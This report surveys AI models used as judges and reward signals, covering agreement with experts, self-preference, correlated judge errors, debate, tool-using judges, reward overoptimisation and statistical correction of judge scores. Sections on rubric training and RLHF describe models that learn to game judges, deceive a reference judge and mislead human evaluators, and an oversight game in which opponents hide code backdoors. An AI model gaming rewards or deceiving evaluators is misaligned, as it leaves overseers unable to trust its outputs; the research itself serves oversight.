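The judge put all six models in the same overall order as the experts, but its scores were less reliable. The experts found that the best model met 61.9% of checklist requirements and the weakest met 37.8%, while the judge's figures were 61.0% and 27.2%. The judge's average quality score for the best model was also 0.4 points too high. These errors matter less to a developer using labels to train a model, who mainly needs to know which answer is better, than to one deciding whether a single piece of work is good enough to accept. The study tested only one judge, so another might be better calibrated.

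The experts still had a real standard, even though they disagreed. For 33 questions, professionals wrote their own answers, and others graded them without knowing that a person had written them. The graders passed 92.4% of these answers, compared with 39.4% of the best model's answers to the same questions.

Model judges did worse in an older legal experiment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for the Polish National Appeal Chamber, then used another model to grade their work. Its grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are well behind current ones. Together with the Korean result, this suggests that knowing the profession is not enough to predict whether a model will judge well, and that much depends on whether it has something definite to compare the answer with.

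### People as the weaker judges

AI labels can be more accurate than human labels on hard questions. Tan and colleagues used mechanical checks in JudgeBench because they expected crowdworkers to favour answers that were longer or sounded more plausible. In the debate experiments of Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the human judges, so a developer who replaced them with GPT-5.2 would have saved money and got better labels.

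*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that judges trained on human labels inherit the biases and inconsistencies of the people who supplied the labels. On JudgeBench, eight of the ten specially trained judges scored between 13% and 40%. Their training data came from crowdworkers or from GPT-4's verdicts, and Tan and colleagues note that such data seldom contain difficult examples. The base models were also small and old, which could explain much of the failure.

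However, specialised training can improve accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored 62%, compared with 41% for a general model of the same size acting as a judge. The comparison favours the reward model because it scores each answer separately, so changing the order of the answers cannot change its verdict. On coding, the reward model scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

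### A judge's preference for its own answers

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. Researchers therefore need an independent standard. Zheng and colleagues used human votes, and found that GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For an early version of Claude the difference was 25%, while GPT-3.5 showed no preference for its own answers. The researchers had too little data to be sure the effect was real.

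In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models can recognise their own text and tend to favour it. This is why Arnal and colleagues chose a judge outside the six models they were testing. However, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, cite evidence that judges prefer familiar text, even if a different model family produced it. A judge from another company may therefore share some of the bias, because many models learn from similar text or from each other's outputs.

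DeShong and colleagues tested whether AI judges scoring a coach for dental hygiene students favoured their own model family or the source of the training data. They trained two small models on advice written by Claude and had five judges score the results. No judge met their criterion for either kind of favouritism. They treat this as a failure to detect bias rather than evidence that there was none. No dental expert had checked the scores.

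JudgeBench suggests that a model can also judge poorly when both answers are its own. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. Self-preference cannot explain the drop, since Claude had written both answers in every pair. The researchers had selected questions that Claude answered inconsistently, and it had trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer whose most capable model judges its own training would often face this problem, because a model has most to learn from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and its verdicts are likely to be weakest on those questions.

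### What this means for cost

Prices alone suggest that AI judges save the most money where human labels are most expensive. A human label cost 12 times as much as an AI label for Lee and colleagues' summaries, and 40 times as much for a single rating of a TikTok comment. The gap would be much larger for EuroExec, where a grader spent fifty minutes on each answer. At $150 an hour, that time would cost $125. A 7,500-word answer is about 10,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. If it wrote a 1,000-token assessment, its label would cost about 7.5 cents, less than a thousandth of the human price. Even if the graders earned $30 an hour, the human label would cost over 300 times as much.

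Whether the cheaper label can replace the expensive one depends on what makes the work hard to judge:

- If the judge lacks the source, the developer can often supply it for the price of some extra reading, because the system being judged has already used the same material.
- If the problem takes long reasoning, a model that reasons for longer can help. This makes each label more expensive, but usually still far cheaper than an expert's.
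- If the judge lacks knowledge, a person may have to write a reference answer. This works best when the question has one correct answer.
- If experts disagree about what is good, a judge may rank answers about as well as one of them, but its scores are a weaker basis for deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work.

The cost per label of a reference answer depends on how often a developer can reuse it. Suppose an expert spends fifty minutes writing one, at a cost of $125. If a model answers that question 100 times during training, the reference adds $1.25 to each label, roughly what an ordinary human label costs. Once deployed, an agent may do each task only once. The reference would then cost $125 per decision, and the expert would already have done the task.

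AI judges are therefore reliable and cheap for routine comparisons, where human labels were already fairly cheap, and for difficult work that comes with a source, a test or a reusable answer. The cost objection still mostly holds for decisions about new work that has none of these, because the judge's labels, though cheapest there relative to a person's, are also hardest to trust.

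## Whether more judging gives better judgements

A developer who doubts a single AI label can usually afford more judging. Even five repeated debates, which take 35 model calls, can cost about as much as one routine human label. The simplest option is to collect several votes, by running one judge repeatedly or using several models. A developer can also pay for a different procedure, such as a debate, longer reasoning, or a judge that runs code.

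### What a vote is worth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and each is right more often than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as more voters join. Nine independent judges that are each right 70% of the time would reach the right verdict by majority 90% of the time.

Judges that make the same mistakes are worth fewer votes. Suppose there are n judges and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If v is the variance of one judge's error, the variance of their average error is

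(v ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With m independent judges it would be v ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If the correlation between judges is 0.5, a hundred judges are worth about two independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above two. Banerjee and colleagues bought 32 votes for each pair of answers. At that correlation, the 32 votes would be worth 1.9 independent ones, for about 22 times the price of a single vote.

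The formula describes how much voting makes verdicts more consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. A single vote is right 78% of the time. A majority of five votes is right about 83% of the time, but with a very large number of votes this falls to 80%, because the majority is then almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second.

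### How much judges' errors overlap

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation on four tests for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story better. In all three, the reference label is the majority choice of 100 people. The fourth test, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot answers is better. The last column gives the accuracy that the panel would have reached if its members had erred independently.

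| Test | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The average correlation between judges on MNLI was 0.391, which limits any panel of similarly correlated judges to the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes. The first five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes, and the other four added 0.22. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating each one's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an ideal panel of independent judges.

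Choosing judges from different companies did little to help. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models.

A panel is still somewhat useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, since finding out takes reference labels. On MNLI the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average, but it took nine times as many calls.

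Using agreement among judges as a sign of safety is riskier. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. A developer who sent only disputed cases to people would miss these errors.

People disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8. That comparison somewhat favours the people, because their majority set the reference labels.

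A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured overlap differently, by counting how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline, because exam questions often include one especially tempting wrong answer that people reasoning independently would also pick.

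Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which allows for the agreement one would expect from two models' accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For example, take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also reflects how confident they are.

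Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. On average, marks had a correlation of 0.84 with CAPA, a measure of how similar two models are. Part of this is because better models tend to be more alike, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

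Kim and colleagues explain that a judge with the wrong answer to a question accepts the same wrong answer from other models and rejects the right one. Judges in their study therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues saw this trend across 130 models. If it continues, extra votes will help less as judges improve.

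### Judges built differently

Errors might overlap less if the judges worked in different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The paper compared Jev with three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 judgements from nine sets of human-rated material, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

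Jev cost $0.063 for the whole job, and the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. But Jev made much the same errors as they did. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's 84 most confident wrong verdicts with the language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. No jury combining the judges was significantly more accurate than its best member.

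The paper also simulated a cascade, in which Jev answers every case and passes those where its confidence is low to a language model. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade could match the best language model's accuracy for less than half the cost. The gain in accuracy over the best single judge was at most 2.7 points, even with the cut-off chosen after seeing the results. A cascade saves money because the cheap judge's confidence indicates which of its answers are likely to be wrong. To raise accuracy much, it also needs a second judge that is right where the first is confidently wrong.

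Some of these shared errors may come from the material the judges were given. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters disagreed among themselves, and the raters may have followed conventions that weren't in the judges' instructions. Adding more votes cannot correct errors caused by a missing convention, but better instructions might.

### Debate before a model judge

Debate is meant to give the judge arguments it would not have found itself. The early experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* mainly used one reading test, in which the debaters could see a story and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using about five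 million model calls.

They compared debate with two alternatives. In direct answering, the judge receives no help. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions it. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every task, but the comparison with direct answering depended on what the judge could see:

- When only the debaters had the article, debate beat direct answering. A judge that read the article itself did better still.
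- When judge and debaters had the same material, debate gave a small advantage or none, even if the debaters were stronger models.

Having the judge read the article takes one call and a three-round debate takes seven, so a developer who has the source should give it to the judge first. Debate is more useful when the source is too long for the judge to read or when someone has to find the relevant part.

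Adding rounds to the debates, giving the judge worked examples, and letting debaters choose the best of several drafts all had little effect on accuracy, even though writing 16 drafts per argument raises the number of calls from seven to at least 97. Stronger debaters did improve judges' accuracy, though less than in earlier studies.

Debate's advantage over consultancy may still matter in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, it convinced judges as easily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers and accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.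 A developer worried about harmful actions would probably prefer that result.

Experiments with newer judges haven't settled whether debate improves judgements. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped GPT-5.2 but not Claude Sonnet 4. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the existing debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight methods, and propose scoring each method by how much it favours telling the truth over deceiving the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that they did not train their debaters to debate or their judges to judge debates. The main proposal is to train models through debate, and results with trained models could be better or worse.

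### Longer reasoning

Having a judge reason for longer has produced both the largest gains and some of the worst value for money. It raised o3-mini's score on JudgeBench by ten points, with a large gain on logic puzzles. For the TikTok comments, it barely improved Qwen3.5's labels and cost ten times as much. When Kohli told all nine judges to reason step by step about the MNLI sentences, the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2% and the correlation between the judges' errors rose to 0.456.

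Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their tests at high reasoning effort. This raised the cost by about a quarter for OpenAI's judge and two-fifths for DeepSeek's, and roughly doubled it for Google's. The language models were significantly more accurate than Jev in four of 27 comparisons at the default settings and in two at high effort. At high effort they also repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors, so the extra reasoning did not correct the mistakes they shared with Jev.

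Switching to each company's more expensive model made little difference either. OpenAI's cost about eight times as much as its cheaper model and Google's about three times as much, but the language models again beat Jev significantly in only four comparisons. Google's and DeepSeek's more expensive models were also older than their cheaper ones.

The type of task probably explains these differences. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to check an answer, so a judge can find an error by following each step. Rating the quality of an essay depends on knowing what the raters meant by each level, and a judge can't work that out by thinking longer.

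### Judges that run code and search

A judge can't get some evidence by reading alone. An agent may report that it fixed a bug, but only running the program shows whether it did. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that look for this evidence by running code, searching the web, inspecting files or dividing the checks among several models.

The survey compares five of these judges with three reward models that reason but use no tools. TIR-Judge, which runs code as it reasons, was the best of the five on all three benchmarks.

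| Benchmark | TIR-Judge | Four other active judges | Three reasoning-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 52.0–87.6% | 80.1–86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 50.2–66.9% | 70.4–73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 44.8–51.9% | 64.6–67.7% |

You et al. conclude that active judges are not uniformly better. Running code should help most on programming questions, but on JudgeBench's programming questions TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 70.7%, while the best reasoning-only model scored 71.4%. On RM-Bench's programming questions, however, TIR-Judge led by 12 points.

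The comparison is weak evidence about the value of tools alone, because the judges differ in their underlying models and training. Those models are also small, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most importantly, the benchmarks consist of pairs of finished answers, with no files to inspect, program state to query or agent's claims to verify, so they leave out most of the work these judges are meant to do.

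Wahi's automatic tests caught harmful changes that a grading model had approved. This is more direct evidence that running tests helps, though the tests used about 3,000 times as many tokens as the models did. The survey gives no cost figures but notes that costs compound when each check depends on the result of the last, and that delays limit the use of tools during training or live monitoring. Tools also create new ways to fail, since a judge with access to the web or a code runner may follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it is checking.

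### Stronger overseers against stronger opponents

In most of these tests, nobody is trying to fool the judge. In the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, an opponent is, and every model has one rating as overseer and another as opponent. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If an overseer and its opponent start out equal and the overseer gains 100 rating points, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 64%. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their scores on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The slope of that relationship shows how much a developer can raise an overseer's rating by paying for a more capable model.

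In debate, more capable judges usually earned higher ratings, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code-auditing game, where the opponent hides a backdoor in a program, the opponent's rating rose steeply with general ability but the overseer's hardly rose. At a 400-point gap in general ability, the overseer's estimated chance of success was close to guessing in debate and only 10% in code auditing. In all four games, it fell to almost nothing beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

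Stronger opponents won more often on code because more of their altered programs worked. Among working backdoors, theirs were no harder to detect, so the result is less alarming than it first appears. But the backdoors were simple, often obvious to a person, and confined to a single program. An attack spread over several files could give the stronger side a greater advantage.

### Which spending has paid off

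Extra spending has improved accuracy most reliably when it gave the judge something it lacked, such as the source material or a test result. Longer reasoning has also helped on problems whose errors show up in the steps. Debate has helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but its benefits have otherwise been inconsistent. Repeated votes are worthwhile in small numbers, to even out occasional mistakes.

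The savings from cheap judges can therefore pay for better oversight of some work, but mostly of work with something to check, where a single judge already does fairly well. For a strategic recommendation, or a code change whose danger no test reveals, a developer could spend a hundred times the price of one label and get the same mistake with more confidence. Agreement among the judges looks much the same whether the extra judging helps or only repeats a mistake, so the developer needs reference labels to tell which is happening.

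## What changes when a model is trained against a judge

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write answers that the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy during training.

Suppose a judge gives top marks to two answers in a hundred, one excellent and one bad, and marks the other 98 correctly. It has marked 99% of the answers correctly, but half of those with top marks are bad. Training makes both kinds of top-marked answer more common, and if the bad kind is easier to write, the model may end up writing mostly that.

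*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many judgements. Bias, such as a tendency to score long answers higher, always shifts scores in the same direction, so a model can keep raising its score by exploiting it. Wahi found the same with automatic prompt rewriting, where repeated optimisation compounded the judge's errors instead of averaging them out.

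### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can train on an imperfect reward before it gets worse. This required judging the true quality of a huge number of answers, which would have cost too much with human raters. They instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the true, or "gold", scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train other reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

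Gao and colleagues then optimised language models against these imperfect copies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the copy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the copy's score kept rising. They call this overoptimisation.

They measured how far optimisation had gone by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the optimised model gives to answers with those of the starting model. These formulas fitted the improvement R in gold score:

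- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at the start, and a larger β makes it decline earlier. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

For best-of-n, d² equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the improvement peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.66 by n = 60,000. At that point the developer has generated 400 times as many answers as at the peak and gotten a worse result. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

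Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, though the researchers found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models did little better than chance. Above that, more labels raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. Using four times as many labels made a substantial difference, but training four times on the same labels made none.

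A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that a larger model does not always need a better reward model. But Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward actively. More capable models might do so, and the formulas could then fail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits some newer methods that train without a separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

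### Training on written criteria

Many developers now have a judge check answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

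For comparison, a panel of three leading models from different companies checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three models rejected.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
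| Weak, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel on about one medical criterion in six. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the apparent progress between checks was false. The rate rose by a similar amount for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

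The damage also showed up on HealthBench, which has its own physician-written criteria. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the strong judge costs substantially more to run, which is partly why weak ones remain common. The cheapest judge may therefore be poor value, even if its labels look acceptable before training.

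A better judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. When the three panel models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the answer from the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Training had made answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

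The panel consists of models, so these gaps are measured against model scores rather than human ones. The researchers checked the panel's members against medical and science experts and found that they agreed with the experts about as well as human graders agree with each other. The panel may still share blind spots with the training judges, and the researchers did each training run only once.

Other rubric experiments also found large gaps. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), trained models' answers scored 0.83 on average, but only 0.42 when a model regraded them under stricter instructions. Stricter grading would lower any model's score, so this gap could exist without overoptimisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore recommends scoring answers with two judges throughout training and watching whether the gap between their scores grows. If one judge is simply harsher by a constant amount, the gap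 stays the same.

Watching a second judge is not always enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. This training made the two kinds much more similar in how well they agreed with the reference on ordinary answers.

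The two kinds of judge differed greatly once models were trained against them. With judges that scored immediately, the training score rose while the reference score fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With judges that reasoned, both scores rose, but the researchers read the answers and found that the models had learned to deceive the reference judge as well. One of these models, with 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and it ranked above much stronger models. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge, which may have helped the same deception work on both.

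### Training on human approval

People can be misled in a similar way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on human assessments of such answers. They had too few human labels for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated their evaluators' quick checks.

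Experienced readers then had three minutes to assess each answer, and programming students had ten minutes for each program. The researchers already knew which answers and programs were correct.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
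| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval did not reflect better answers. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They seemed to try just as hard, since they used the full three minutes both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. After training, the model's wrong answers were more consistent and its wrong programs were harder to read.

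When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Replacing an AI judge with a hurried person would therefore not remove the problem. The study did not test whether the models would also have misled an expert with fifty minutes, and the models are small and old.

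### More labels and more optimisation

Cheap labels let developers get more out of training against a judge, which also makes the judge's faults matter more. The price of human labels limited how accurate the reward model was, and so how long training stayed useful. It never limited how long developers could train, because the reward model does the scoring.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this limit depends on the number of labels. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting model (the square of Gao and colleagues' d), the greatest achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

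√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. More optimisation could help while K is below log M, but above that point it brings no benefit and risks making the model worse.

With $10,000, a developer can buy 10,000 human labels at $1 each or a million AI labels at $0.01 each. If the labels are equally good, the formula gives √(log 1,000,000 ÷ log 10,000) ≈ 1.22, so a hundredfold fall in price yields about 22% more improvement. To get that extra improvement, the developer has to let K rise by 50%.

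Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It explained 99% of the variation in their smallest reward models' best scores, compared with 57% for a straight line. A formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. The pattern persisted when the researchers randomly reversed a third of the labels.

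Unlike these random errors, a judge's bias does not average out over more labels. The experiments had no such bias, because the labels came from the same model that defined true quality. If the judge is biased, a reward model trained on a million labels learns the bias more precisely than one trained on 10,000. The additional optimisation then moves the model further towards what the judge wrongly favours, as well as towards true quality. A developer who uses cheap labels to train for longer therefore needs a more accurate judge, which may cost more per label and takes more work to check.

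Scoring answers directly, without a reward model, takes far more judgements. A full run in Liu and colleagues' study had 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 answers each, or more than 1.2 million judgements. At $1 each, human judgements would have cost over $1.2 million. But the researchers used as many processors to run a reasoning judge as to train the model. Over a million judgements, even a judge with very few exploitable faults has many chances to reward answers that exploit them.

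### Refreshing the judge

The same low price also makes it practical to replace labels as the model changes. A developer can pause training, collect labels on the new answers, train a new reward model and continue. With human raters, each round is expensive and slow.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted improvement is

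R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the judge over k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the improvement. At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds give 1.69 times the improvement of one round, and ten rounds give 3.3 times. These multiples are probably too high for many short rounds, because the formula is unreliable at small distances. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

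The calculation also assumes that each new reward model is as good for the new answers as the first was for the original ones. That is plausible if the new labels are correct. If they come from the same biased judge, they keep the reward model close to the judge without bringing it closer to the truth. In the rubric experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues had the judge score every new answer directly, so no label was out of date, but training with the weak judge still went wrong.

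A developer can try to correct the judge by using a stronger model, which greatly reduced false credits in those experiments. Another option is to update the rubric when new faults appear. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that found fixed rubrics become outdated as models change. Fresh criteria can reveal problems that the old ones miss. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), optimising for one set of criteria raised the score on that set, but the score on a second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Someone still has to notice which faults the old criteria missed, and another model may miss them too.

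Stopping training earlier is a cheaper precaution, if the developer can tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrank while the model was still learning the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training score was still rising at that point. This sign can show when learning from the rubric has stalled, but it cannot show whether the rubric contains the wrong criteria.

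### Judges related to the model they assess

A developer may use one model to write training examples and the same model, or a related one, to judge the model trained on them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this biases the judgments in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models to imitate each set of answers. The three original models then judged the trained copies against one another.

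The researchers calculated a leakage score, the percentage by which an imitator's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average under both teachers. If two imitators are equally good, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other's teacher does.

| Relationship between judge and writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
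| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for one small model and one pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini. The bias almost disappeared when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for the two small models. All the large scores in the main experiment involved Gemini, so the effect may depend on how different the teachers' styles are. Rewriting answers to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini. DeShong and colleagues' study of dental coaching found no clear bias towards the source of the training data.

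Leakage is harder to spot than self-preference, because the judges could not reliably recognise their imitators' writing. It was much weaker when the related model supplied only preferences between answers, as in RLAIF, and the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. At 5.2%, each of two equally good imitators would win about 53% of the time under one judge and 47% under the other. RLAIF by itself may cause little leakage, but the imitation training that often comes before it can cause much more.

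A judge from another family avoids the closest relationships, although models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. The researchers also tried to correct the bias, using comparisons that people had already labelled. They measured it as the difference between how often the judge wrongly favoured a related model and how often it wrongly favoured the other model. Changing the judge's instructions did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

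## How many human labels it takes to check a judge

Measuring how often a judge agrees with reference labels does not take many labels. In the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, 1,200 test comments were enough to estimate GPT-5.2's agreement, 84.4%, to within about two percentage points. But a developer usually wants to measure the system being judged, such as how often its answers are correct or its actions harmful. A judge with 84% agreement could overestimate or underestimate that rate by up to 16 percentage points.

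A developer can use reference labels to correct the judge's figure, and using the judge can reduce the number of reference labels needed. Statisticians have calculated the size of this reduction.

### Correcting the judge's average

The main method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others published in *Science* in 2023. A judge scores a very large set of answers, and people score a small random sample of the same kind. The judge scores the sample too, so the developer can see how far its average is from the people's and correct for the difference:

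estimate = judge's average on the large set + (people's average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose a judge passes 84% of 100,000 answers. In a sample of 500, it passes 430 (86%) and experts pass 390 (78%). The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on the sample, so we subtract 8 points from 84% and estimate a true pass rate of 76% for the large set.

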